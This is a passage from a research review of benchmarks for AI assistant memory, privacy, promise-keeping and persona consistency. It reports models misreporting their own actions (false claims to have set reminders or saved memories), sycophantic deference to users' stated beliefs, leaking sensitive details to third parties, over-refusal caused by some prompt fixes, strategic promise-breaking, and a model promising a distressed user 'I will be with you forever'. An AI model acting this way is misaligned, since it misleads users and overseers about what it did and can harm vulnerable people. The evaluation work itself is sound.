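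On this view, an assistant with memory is unusually risky because it mixes information from settings that people normally keep apart. The same memory store may hold what the user said while preparing for a doctor's appointment, a meeting with a lawyer and a date.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models respect these boundaries when they write to other people. It uses ten imaginary users with an average of 147 personal details each, on subjects such as health, money and relationships. The model receives all the details and a task, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord or applying for a bank loan. On average, a task needs about 7 of the details, while about 84 clearly don't belong in it.

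The benchmark has two scores. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that the message includes. The violation rate is the share of sensitive details that the model reveals in the wrong setting at least once, across all tasks and several attempts at each. If the model has probability p of revealing a detail in one reply, the probability that it reveals the detail at least once in n replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 5% risk per reply becomes 23% over five replies.

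With five attempts at each task, GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but also the lowest completeness, 44.0%. Qwen-3 32B had the highest violation rate, 69.1%, with a completeness of 57.6%. GPT-5 was almost as complete as Qwen (56.6%) with a much lower violation rate (25.1%), so the trade-off between the two measures isn't strict. The violations included telling a landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended and telling an emergency room about a withheld $3,500 bonus.

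Mireshghallah and colleagues stress that violations accumulate. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, with a single attempt at each. A cumulative count can only go up, so the increase doesn't mean that the model became more likely to commit violations. It is still the right count for the user, because a single leak is enough to expose a secret. A separate experiment does show a change in behaviour. As the researchers added more out-of-place details to GPT-5's memory and kept the necessary ones fixed, violations rose steadily and completeness stayed the same.

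Labelling every combination of detail and task by hand would be impractical, so GPT-5 did it while playing three characters with different attitudes to privacy. The benchmark uses only the labels on which all three agreed. This limits the test to fairly clear cases, but because GPT-5 supplied the labels, it was tested partly against its own judgement. The rates may also miss some disclosures, because the LLM judge counted a detail as revealed only if the message stated it in full, so a broad hint about a divorce wouldn't count.

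Instructions to protect privacy made GPT-5 reveal less of everything, including what the task required. Training may work better. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model trained to consider context kept its violation rate on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. That would be a real improvement if the model still shares what each task needs.

A model can also apply a stored preference in the wrong setting. A user who likes jokes and emoji probably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax office. *BenchPreS* measures how often a model misapplies preferences in this way and how often it applies them where they belong. Models that followed preferences more faithfully also misapplied them more often.

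### Irrelevant memories and flattery: PersistBench

A memory can also be out of place when nobody but the user sees the reply. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a short list of facts about a user, ten on average, followed by a question. In 200 cross-domain samples, some of the facts come from a part of the user's life unrelated to the question. For example, an assistant might mention that a user struggled at school when the user asks about a rash. Models did worst with this combination of education memories and health questions.

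Failure rates on these samples ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3, with a median of 53%. When the researchers randomly swapped the lists of facts between samples, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. The models were therefore reacting to particular tempting memories, not simply mentioning whatever they were given.

The 53% failure rate comes from samples chosen to be hard, so it doesn't show how often assistants misuse memory in ordinary conversations. The researchers used a search procedure that repeatedly rewrote samples to make several models fail, then selected those that also made other models fail. A sample counts as a failure if any one of three replies misuses a memory, so a model with a 53% rate could have failed in as few as 18% of its replies. The rate is useful for comparing models on hard cases, but measuring an everyday rate requires counting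 how often assistants misuse memory when replying to real messages.

PersistBench also includes 200 samples on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In each, the list of memories contains a belief or self-description, and the question has an answer that shouldn't depend on it. For example, an assistant that remembers a user thinks diversification is for cowards should still give sound advice when the user asks how many shares a beginner should own. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed on 59% of the samples. Failures were much less common without the memories, so memory made an existing tendency worse. This problem differs from the cross-domain one because the assistant only has to stop treating the user's belief as evidence, not forget it.

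A third set of 100 samples asks questions that can't be answered well without a memory, so a model can't pass by ignoring its memories. GPT-4o failed on only 13% of the cross-domain samples, but it also failed on 53% of the questions that needed a memory, because it mostly ignored what it knew about the user. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, with failure rates of 18% and 2%, which shows that a model can be restrained and still use memories when it needs them.

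Instructions helped more here than in CIMemories. Telling models to ignore memories by default reduced both misuse and useful recall, but an automatically improved prompt gave a better balance by telling models to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's opinions as facts. Pulipaka and colleagues tested such prompts on five models, while the CIMemories experiment used only GPT-5 and three hand-written prompts, so the two results don't really conflict.

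### Leaving a memory unspoken: Before Bringing It Up

A memory can be relevant to a conversation and still be tactless to mention, such as a memory of a user's dead father who loved to cook. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) studied this kind of tact through interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. Eight of the interviews focused on memory. One user was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because the user had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another asked for an iced drink and was reminded not to have anything cold, based on an old preference. A third wanted the companion to ask permission before using a memory, while others wanted to be able to inspect and correct what it had stored.

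The users also wanted some things remembered. One liked it when the companion asked whether the jasmine from an earlier conversation had dried yet, and another was annoyed at having to give the same instructions twice. The interviews included too few people to show how common these wishes are, but they do show that the same person may want both more and less remembering.

From the interviews, the researchers wrote a long prompt called Reconsider. It tells a model to put each memory through five checks in order:

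1. **Validity.** Whose information is it, and is it still true?
2. **Permission.** Has the user closed the subject or asked the assistant to check first?
3. **Added value.** Would the reply be worse without it?
4. **Present justification.** Is there a reason to use it now?
5. **Scope.** Does the memory support what the assistant is about to infer from it?

Depending on the results of the five checks, the model ignores the memory, uses it silently, mentions it or asks first. In the lasagne example, the memory of the father's death is accurate, and the user hasn't forbidden the subject. But the recipe would be no worse without that memory, so the model should ignore it. If the user is allergic to nuts, the allergy passes all five checks, and the model can leave nuts out of the recipe without mentioning that it remembers. A good result on one check can't make up for failing another, so the model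 shouldn't use even a useful memory if the user has forbidden it.

To test the prompt, Guo and colleagues wrote 80 short scenarios and had five models answer each one twice, once with Reconsider and once with a few brief rules. This produced 400 pairs of replies. Two LLM judges, GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, chose the better reply in each pair without knowing which prompt or model had produced it:

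| Judge | Preferred Reconsider | Preferred brief rules | No difference | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Pro | 146 | 85 | 169 | +15 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 203 | 112 | 85 | +23 points |

In one scenario, a user who had been anxious about an exam for two weeks had finished it and wanted to celebrate. With the brief rules, DeepSeek suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which brought them back up. With Reconsider, it mentioned only that some tension could now ease, then suggested a meal or a film.

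Restraint can also go too far. Another user said they were sleeping badly because of "that thing", and the history contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With the brief rules, Grok named both and asked which one the user meant. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't guess and asked the user to explain. Both judges preferred the reply that used the memories.

The overall result is weaker than the margins suggest. The judges gave the same verdict on only 220 of the 400 pairs, and on GPT's replies they disagreed about which prompt was better overall. For GPT and Claude, the results don't clearly favour Reconsider. The long prompt also contains general advice on conversation, which could have improved the replies without the memory checks. When the researchers compared it on two models with a version that kept the general advice but removed the checks, the margins shrank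 to between 6 and 8 points. The scenarios also came from the same interviews as the prompt.

Most importantly, no user judged any of the replies. Tact depends on how each user takes a remark, and a short scenario doesn't give an LLM judge enough information to predict this reliably. Some users would be hurt if the assistant mentioned their father again, and others would be hurt if it never mentioned him. The study gives designers a useful vocabulary and some evidence that a prompt can change a model's behaviour in the intended direction, but it doesn't show that users prefer the result.

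### Does a suppressed memory count as forgotten?

These tests score what an assistant writes, so they can't rule out that it still uses the memory without mentioning it, or that it has stopped using the memory but still has it in storage.

An assistant asked to forget a user's job application might never mention it again, but start recommending courses on interview technique. A judge looking for the application in its replies would find nothing, but as Guo and colleagues write, "Implicit use is still use". A stricter test would compare the assistant with a copy that had never heard of the application. If their recommendations differed noticeably over many attempts, the assistant would still be using the memory. PersistBench makes a similar comparison, for a different purpose, in its experiments with swapped and removed memories.

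Even identical replies wouldn't prove that a memory was deleted, because a copy could remain in storage and resurface after a software update or leak in a security breach. Reconsider, for example, leaves every memory in the prompt and relies on the model to ignore some of them. Confirming deletion requires access to the storage itself, which outside researchers rarely have with commercial assistants.

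This matters only when the user has asked for deletion, and a good leakage score is then necessary but not sufficient. For the old address, the antidepressant or the father's death, the assistant only needs to avoid mentioning them at the wrong moments.

Tests of silence also have to deal with the assistant that passes by remembering nothing. The benchmarks differ in how they handle this:

| Test | Demand it mainly covers | Deletion requests | What counts against forgetting too much |
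|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | Superseded facts | Partly: items the user withdraws | Each missing current fact lowers the score |
| HorizonBench | Superseded preferences | No | 41% of questions concern unchanged preferences |
| MemoryAgentBench | Superseded facts | No | The newest fact is needed for the answer |
| MemOps | Deletion and superseded facts | Yes | Questions about facts the user wanted to keep |
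| *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* | Deletion | Yes | Nothing, for the facts behind a deleted conclusion |
| CIMemories | Keeping information in its setting | No | A separate completeness score |
| PersistBench | Irrelevant memories | No | 100 samples that need a memory |
| Before Bringing It Up | Tact | Some scenarios set limits on use | Judges can prefer the reply that uses more |

Separate scores, as in CIMemories and PersistBench, are more informative than a combined one like FAMA because they show which mistake a system makes. For example, PersistBench tested a filter that passed on only memories whose embeddings were sufficiently similar to the question. Raising the similarity threshold from 0% to 60% cut the average cross-domain failure rate from 50% to 0% and the sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%.

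## Controlled tests of promises and consistent conduct

Researchers have also started to test whether assistants keep their promises and behave consistently. These tests cover four abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a user spends several weeks planning a surprise party for a sister with an assistant's help:

- **Recalling the user's plans.** The user said the party is on Saturday the 14th. The assistant should know this when it helps with the shopping list.
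- **Honouring a standing agreement.** The user said, "Never message my family without checking with me first," and the assistant agreed. Weeks later, it should show the user an invitation before sending it.
- **Keeping its own promise.** The assistant said, "I'll remind you on Thursday to collect the cake." The user should get a reminder on Thursday.
- **Remaining the same character.** The assistant was brisk and funny when the planning began. It shouldn't become stiff or gushing three weeks later for no reason.

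An assistant can manage one of these and fail at another, as with the agreement about Spanish homework.

### The parts of a commitment

Computer scientists have used formal accounts of commitment since the 1990s to describe how software agents deal with one another. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, apply one of these to chatbots. They write a commitment as ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. If a user asks for a reminder to pay the rent and the assistant replies "I'll remind you tomorrow", the six parts are:

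| Part | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| x, the debtor | Who owes the action | The assistant |
| y, the creditor | Who is owed it | The user |
| α, the action | What the debtor must do | Send a reminder about the rent |
| φ, the condition | What has to happen first | Tomorrow arrives |
| δ, the time window | When the action still counts | Before the bank closes, say |
| ρ, the release | What ends the commitment early | The user writes, "Never mind, I've paid" |

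The assistant keeps its promise if it sends the reminder at 9 a.m., but not if it sends it at midnight. If the user pays this evening and tells the assistant, the promise no longer applies, and a reminder tomorrow would be a small mistake.

A standing agreement has the same parts. In the Spanish homework example, the condition is that the student brings an exercise, the action is to give only hints, and the window lasts until the student ends the agreement. The condition can be met many times, and the assistant has to act correctly each time.

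Tang and colleagues exclude remarks about the future that aren't commitments, such as statements of ability ("I can set reminders"), suggestions ("you could set a phone alarm") and polite closings ("feel free to ask anytime"). They separately count promises that depend on the user's next message, since the assistant is certain to be running when that message arrives.

### Promises that an assistant cannot keep

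Most chatbots run only when the user writes to them. If such a chatbot says "I'll remind you tomorrow", nothing will happen tomorrow, however good its memory is. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment. A tester who knows which tools the chatbot has can detect one from a single reply, without waiting to see what happens. There are three types:

- **Capability failure.** The assistant has no means of performing the action. It says "I'll email you the summary" without an email tool, or "I'll remember that next time" without a memory.
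- **Temporal failure.** The assistant won't be running at the right time and has no way to schedule anything.
- **Agentive failure.** The action depends on somebody else, and the assistant can't pass the request on. "A colleague will call you back" is the typical case.

Two related failures also count. In a false action claim, the assistant says "Reminder set" when no reminder exists. In an unanchored promise, the assistant promises an action and has the right tool for it but never calls the tool.

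The benchmark has 293 requests for something to happen later: reminders, monitoring, callbacks, delayed deliveries and requests to remember a fact for next time. Tang and colleagues gave them to four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters, in five setups. The table shows how often the replies failed when the prompt didn't explain when the assistant would run:

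| Setup | What the assistant can do | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Reply to messages | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | Also check the time, calculate and search documents | 32.8% |
| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus schedule tasks and reminders | 14.8% |
| Memory | Basic tools, plus save notes for later sessions | 28.8% |
| Tickets | Basic tools, plus pass requests to a human team | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2% of their replies contained an empty commitment and 8.7% claimed an action that never happened. Another 41.2% openly declined or told the user another way to get the result. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B.

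Models did worst on requests to remember something. Without tools, they failed on 82.0% of these requests, averaged over a general assistant and a customer-service version. Even with a memory tool available, models claimed in 10.4% of all replies to have saved something when they hadn't called the tool. If a user mentions a shellfish allergy and gets such a reply, a recall benchmark would later detect only that the allergy is missing, not that the assistant had falsely assured the user it was saved.

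The customer-service version failed less often overall, at 30.6% without tools, but 27.3% of its promises were made on other people's behalf, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies without tools and never made a false action claim in 5,860 replies. Without tools, it mostly declined openly, and when it had a scheduler, it often asked a question first, such as what time the user wanted the reminder. The test stops after one turn, so it can't show whether the model set the reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, though that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

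### How common are empty promises?

The 45.9% applies to conversations in which the user has just asked for something to happen later. Tang and colleagues searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations for such requests, but no candidate passed their review. In those conversations, mostly from 2023 and 2024, people asked chatbots to write things and rarely asked them to act later. Instead, the researchers took 114 requests from voice-assistant commands and 26 from customer-support messages, and wrote the other 153 from templates.

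Without tools, the models failed on 26.2% of the voice commands, 12.0% of the support requests and 51.7% of the templated requests. The rate is highest for the templated requests partly because they include nearly all the requests to remember something.

Tang and colleagues also estimated how often versions of ChatGPT without tools made empty promises in real conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their software flagged 2.7 per 1,000 replies, but human reviewers confirmed only 7 of the 49 cases they checked, which lowers the estimate to about 0.4 per 1,000. Many of the false alarms were promises inside a story or email the user had asked for. Empty promises were rare in ordinary chat, but they may become more common as people start to use assistants for errands.

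The checking software was more reliable on the benchmark itself. Two people labelled 300 replies, with 100 in common, and agreed almost perfectly on the outcome (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The software flagged 92% of the failures they found, but they judged only 69% of the replies it flagged to be failures. Removing these false alarms, without adding the failures it missed, would lower the 45.9% to 31.5%. The software also checks only that the assistant called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

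### Three fixes and their cost

An assistant could avoid every empty promise by refusing every request. Tang and colleagues therefore report over-refusal too, which is the share of requests the assistant could have carried out but declined. They tried three fixes:

- **Stating the facts.** A short paragraph in the prompt tells the model when it runs and what it remembers.
- **Giving instructions.** The prompt also tells the model to call the right tool immediately or say that it can't help.
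- **Checking and rewriting.** Software checks each reply and has the model rewrite any reply that fails.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler | Added over-refusal, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | |
| Stating the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Giving instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Checking and rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

Stating the facts nearly halves the failures when the assistant has no tools, and it has no drawbacks. It doesn't help when the assistant has a scheduler, because knowing that it can't act between messages doesn't make a model call the scheduler. Instructions prevent more failures, but they also make models decline to set reminders when they could have.

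Rewriting looks best, but its figures probably overstate the benefit because the same software triggered the rewrites and scored the results. Rewriting also never adds a missing tool call, so a user who asked for a reminder gets an honest reply instead of a false promise, but no reminder.

### Acting when the moment comes

An agent can make a promise it is able to keep and still fail to keep it. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right moment prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this ability with a simulated week based on Virtual Week, a board-game-style psychological test. At each of 80 steps, the agent continues with an everyday activity and decides whether any of its tasks is due. One task is to take asthma medication at 21:00. Another is to book an appointment when a slot opens, which the agent discovers only if it checks the right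 source. The simulation also cancels, changes or reschedules some tasks.

The score is again an F1, but it counts actions instead of words. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of due tasks the agent carries out, FP is the number of actions it takes that weren't due, and FN is the number of due tasks it misses. An agent that performs two of three due tasks and one that the user cancelled scores 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67.

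The best method, which let the agent switch on regular prompts to check for news, scored 65.1%. A written to-do list scored 62.8% and led to the fewest wrong actions among the competitive methods. Automatic prompts every 30 minutes helped most with changed plans, but the score fell to 57.8% because agents did too many things that weren't due. Agents that remembered more often also tended to act too often.

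The simulation assigns these tasks, so the agent never promises to do them. Later work uses the same idea to design memory systems, such as the one in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which stores pending intentions and decides separately when to act on them.

Tang and colleagues also cite studies of agents that could have done what they said but didn't. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) concerns agents that agree to follow a procedure and then violate it in the same turn. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concerns models that break public promises in strategic situations when they gain from it. Better memory is unlikely to prevent these failures, because the models haven't forgotten what they promised.

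*NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026) uses "commitment" differently, to mean a fact or rule that an agent must hold on to during a task. In one of the 144 tasks, a dispatcher must pick a courier who has both a verified badge and relay approval, but later notes make an unqualified courier look eligible. The benchmark scores the final choice and, separately, the answers to questions about which rule still applies. One small model picked the right courier but got every question about the rule wrong.

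When Jia scored 32 combinations of model and supporting software on these questions instead of the final answers, 31 changed rank. Reviewers found that 45 of 96 answers the scoring software had marked wrong were correct, so some of the scores are too low. Jia reports that at least 30 combinations still change rank after correcting for these errors. The result is a useful warning against judging conduct by outcomes alone, but each task fits in one prompt and the agent has no obligations to anyone.

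### Who can cancel a promise

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen et al., 2026) studies what happens when someone tries to cancel an assistant's promise. In a scripted workplace chat, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Later, someone says not to bother. The assistant should drop the promise if that person is Alice, someone Alice has put in charge of the decision, or someone whom company policy allows to cancel it. By default, a colleague or manager has no right to cancel it. If a colleague says Alice has changed her mind, the assistant should ask Alice.

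The researchers built 1,440 episodes from 15 such situations and tested six models. They used a quarter of the episodes to develop the test and report results for the rest. The first three columns of figures below show how often each model made a mistake when the prompt contained no policy on who may cancel:

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Kept a promise after a valid cancellation | Dropped a promise after an invalid one, without asking | Fully correct, no policy | Fully correct, with policy |
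|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 32% | 61% | 25% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8% | 67% | 18% | 32% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 53% | 19% | 36% | 59% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 31% | 4% | 64% | 35% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% | 58% | 29% | 49% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% | 50% | 81% |

Llama's failures are mostly forgetting, since it drops promises just as often when nobody has cancelled them. Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma typically acknowledge Alice's cancellation but still book the room when the agenda is ready. The larger models keep track of the cancellation but accept one from almost anyone. After a colleague's direct request, Qwen3.8 27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. Nearly all the models also followed a colleague's instruction to go ahead after Alice had cancelled.

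Further experiments gave the models some of the missing information. A note recording only that the promise was open and owed to Alice raised the rate at which Gemma carried out cancelled promises from 53% to 74%. The note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Recording the cancellation as well lowered the rate to 32%. A memory system that stores "promised Alice a room" therefore also needs to store whether the promise still stands.

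The models could also keep their own list of promises. Keeping a list nearly eliminated the error for Gemma and Qwen3.5 9B, but without a policy the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. The list and the policy worked best together. GPT-6 Luna was fully correct in 83% of runs with both, compared with 49% with the policy alone. Qwen3.5 9B improved only from 44% to 48%.

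The researchers wrote the promise into every transcript in the same words, so no model produced it on its own. Each episode also takes place in one continuous channel, with 10 or 29 steps, so it's unclear whether models would keep the promise more or less often if they had to retrieve it from memory in a new session.

### Standing agreements that nobody spells out

The instructions in BEAM are explicit, whereas LoCoMo-Plus tests a looser kind of agreement in which the user never gives an instruction. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user preparing for an important exam wants to minimize distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a new television series. Many answers would be reasonable in general, but a good one takes the exam into account.

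To build such cases, the researchers had language models write short exchanges that reveal a person's goal, state of mind, values or circumstances. Human reviewers kept the exchanges worth remembering. A model then wrote a later question for each one, and the researchers removed pairs whose wording was too similar. They inserted the remaining pairs into LoCoMo's conversations. An LLM judge accepts any reply that fits the earlier remark, whatever its wording.

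| Model or system | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full conversation | 71.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o, full conversation | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem | 59.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.2% | 15.8% |

These models are old, and current ones would presumably do better. The gap is still informative because the same models, given the same conversations, did far better when asked directly for a fact. The judge's standard is debatable. It gives credit for showing awareness of the earlier remark, but the user with the exam may just want an evening off. The assistant also took no part in the earlier conversation, so it never agreed to guard the user's study time.

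### Learning how a user wants to be treated

In MemPABench, the assistant helps create its own conversation history. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases the benchmark's four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with the names and places changed. Each user has preferences about 14 aspects of the assistant's conduct, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting, and these preferences can differ between work and personal life.

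Each user has 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months. In 94 of them, the assistant and a model playing the user interact live, using tools that can send messages or change a calendar. The user never names a preferred setting but reacts when the assistant gets it wrong. The other five sessions are scripted events that each change one preference. For example, after the assistant sends a message too soon, a user who had let it act freely might want it to ask first.

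After the last session, short tests put the assistant in situations where it must choose how to behave. Five more tests come just before the scripted changes. The table gives averages over four models. Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time.

| Memory | Right choice | Right for both work and personal life | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
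| Search over past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| A written file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The researchers supply the right setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The second column of figures covers only preferences that differ between work and personal life, and the third only those that change.

Search-based memory brought no overall benefit because it found the wrong material. In a sample of tests, a relevant preference appeared in 7 of 334 prompts from the three search-based systems, compared with 60 of 111 from the written file. In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder. All the systems had stored the objection, but a search over past messages returned the reminder and not the objection, and the assistant then chose to send more reminders. The agreement about Spanish homework could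 be lost in the same way.

The written file helped the assistant keep up with changes but made it apply preferences too widely. One user wanted to handle personal tasks one at a time, but the file recorded this as a general rule. Most of the models then applied the rule to work tasks, where the user wanted related tasks grouped together.

Models that know a preference also don't always act on it. When the researchers supplied the right setting, models nearly always selected it. But after a correct choice, 60% of replies matched the setting well for the five hardest settings, compared with 95% for the others. In one reply, a model that had chosen to hide its reasoning still gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:".

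The MemPABench study has only four users, and Gemini 3.8 Flash both simulated them and graded the replies. The users reveal their preferences through corrections, whereas a standing agreement usually begins with an explicit request. MemPABench is still the closest of these tests to a standing agreement in practice, because the assistant's mistakes shape what the user says next.

### Staying in character

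An assistant can keep every agreement and still change its manner. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds. Some were interviews about the character, and others were made up of ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. At ten points, the researchers added test questions to a copy of the conversation so far, to measure the effect of length without disturbing the original.

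The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster during ordinary requests. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire also moved towards those they gave without a character. This happened even though the character instructions were always in the prompt and every conversation fitted in the context window. The conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats, so most users wouldn't see the full effect in one session.

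Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a related change in practical work. For *CONTEXTECHO*, they collected 57 real sessions with AI coding tools and asked models unrelated questions at various points. A model that would normally deny having preferences might say that its favourite programming language is Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much a model sounded like its usual self, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after a real session than after meaningless text of the same length. The change came early rather than building up, and one short exchange restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured. Many users wouldn't mind a model stating such a preference, but some models also wrote much longer replies and ignored formatting instructions.

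Neither study follows a character from one session to the next. *PICon* (2026) does this in a simple way, asking chatbots the same basic personal questions in a new session with no record of the first. Average consistency ranged from 0.31 for a system called Consistent LLM to 0.92 for DeepPersona, with the commercial service Character.ai at 0.55. A chatbot's answers can vary between fresh sessions even without drift, so a test of drift over months needs to measure this variation first.

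*Best Friends, Not Forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) presents ANCHOR, which examines companions over longer histories, with 2,008 simulated conversations, 27 personas and three memory configurations. According to the summary in *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ANCHOR tests whether a companion keeps a consistent character. "Trajectory accuracy" was 44.4%, and recall of the user's state was near chance in every memory configuration. The 44.4% is hard to interpret without a chance level for comparison, but the recall result suggests that the memory configurations did little to help companions keep track of how the user was doing.

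Storing a description of a character may not be enough to preserve the character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies agents whose character is still visible in the conversation but no longer appears in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the conversation. It concludes that the system prompt is a particularly robust way to maintain a character, and that without it, whether the character persists depends on what happens next in the conversation. An app could therefore weaken its companion's character by moving it from the system prompt into ordinary memory.

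### Which tests cross sessions?

The tests differ a good deal in how much of a relationship they cover:

| Test | What it covers | How far it extends |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, Empty Commitments | The assistant's own promises | One turn |
| Jia, NeuroState-Bench | Rules and facts within a task | One prompt |
| Liu and Gabriel, PM-Bench | Tasks the simulation assigns | One simulated week |
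| Wei and colleagues, promise release | A promise written by the researchers | One chat channel |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues, Persistent Personas | An assigned character | One long conversation |
| Ding and colleagues, ContextEcho | The assistant's usual manner | One coding session |
| Li and colleagues, LoCoMo-Plus | The user's unstated goals and values | One reply after a fixed history of many sessions |
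| *PICon* | An assigned character | Two sessions with no memory between them |
| ANCHOR | A companion's character | Simulated long-term conversations |
| Li and colleagues, MemPABench | How the user wants to be treated | 99 sessions, 94 of them live |

None of these tests checks whether an assistant keeps a promise it made in an earlier session. Tang and colleagues let the assistant make its own promises but end the test after one turn. Wei and colleagues check what happens later, but they write the promise themselves and stay in the same channel, so neither test covers a case like the reminder about the cake.

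### When an assistant should change

Consistency can be a mistake when circumstances change. Wei and colleagues rightly count it as an error if an assistant books Alice's room after she has cancelled, even though the assistant is in a sense keeping its word. An assistant that keeps giving hints after the student's exams are over makes the same mistake.

The same problem affects scores for character. In the conversations that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied, models playing a character were at first more willing than usual to answer harmful requests. As the character faded, they refused more of these. A test that measured only faithfulness to the character would treat this improvement as a loss. (In the interview-style conversations, the models also refused more harmless requests, so the change wasn't purely good.)

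Some promises are bad from the start. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a simulated conversation between Qwen 3 32B and a distressed user who was withdrawing from other people. The model drifted from its normal manner and promised, "I will be with you forever." The user would be better off if the assistant gently took back this promise and helped them find other support. When the researchers limited how far the model's internal activity could move from its usual character, it still comforted the user but encouraged contact with other people.

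A justified revision has a reason that the assistant could give the user, such as a cancellation, a new fact or a risk of harm. Drift is a change in behaviour without such a reason. A score based only on similarity between early and late behaviour can't distinguish the two, so a test also needs a record of what happened in between. Because MemPABench schedules each change of preference, it has this record and can penalize an assistant both for changing too early and for failing to change.

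The assistant should usually also tell the user about the change, and Wei and colleagues included this in their strictest measure. If Alice had put a colleague in charge and the colleague cancelled the room, the assistant was supposed to drop the promise and let Alice know. GPT-6.1 Sol never told her without a policy, but told her in 88% of runs when a policy asked for this.

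## Records of real long-term conversations

Nearly all the tests described so far use invented users, so they can't show how often answering a real message requires information from earlier messages. RealCompanion, which Behnam and colleagues released in October 2026, can give an estimate. It contains the conversations of ten people who used an AI companion app for their own purposes and agreed to the release. The users sent 12,795 of the 27,218 messages, the companion sent 14,329, and the app generated the other 94.

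Each conversation spans 36 to 120 days, but some people used the app far more than others. One person exchanged 115 messages with the companion over nine active days, and another exchanged 12,627 over 95 active days. The two heaviest users account for 73% of all messages. The app is designed for friendly chat rather than tasks, and the companion often speaks first.

### How a message gets its label

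Each item in the main test starts from a message that a user sent, not from a question written for the test. Language models and fixed rules then worked out whether a good reply needed anything from outside the current exchange. For example, one user described going without make-up and added, "As I mentioned yesterday, I really dislike cosmetics". The labelling had five steps:

1. A model identified what the message referred to and where to look for it, in this case a conversation from an earlier day.
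2. The software found five candidate messages. After checking each one, it kept a single message from the day before.
3. A fixed rule classified the item as needing a specific earlier exchange.
4. A model wrote a reference reply using only the user's message, the recent thread and the verified message.
5. A model checked that this evidence supported the reply. The researchers repaired or withdrew items that failed.

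The second step can remove a proposed link to the past but can't add one, so a link removed by mistake makes memory look less necessary than it is.

The researchers keep three samples apart because each answers a different question:

| Sample | Usable items | Selection | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,169 | User messages, whether or not they need the past | Estimating how often the past is needed |
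| Enriched | 364 | Other user messages that the procedure found to need the past | Testing systems when the past is needed |
| Control | 434 | Messages that open a session and need nothing earlier | Testing whether systems leave the past alone |

The random sample includes only 40 messages that need the past, too few for most comparisons between systems. Adding the enriched sample would bring the total to 404 but make it look as if 26% of messages (404 of 1,533) needed the past.

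### How often do messages need the past?

In the random sample, 3.4% of messages (40 of 1,169) refer to something from an earlier conversation, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 4.6%. In the same sample, 86.3% refer to something in the current thread, and 10.3% refer to nothing earlier. A search through 11,369 user messages outside the sample gave a similar rate, 3.2%.

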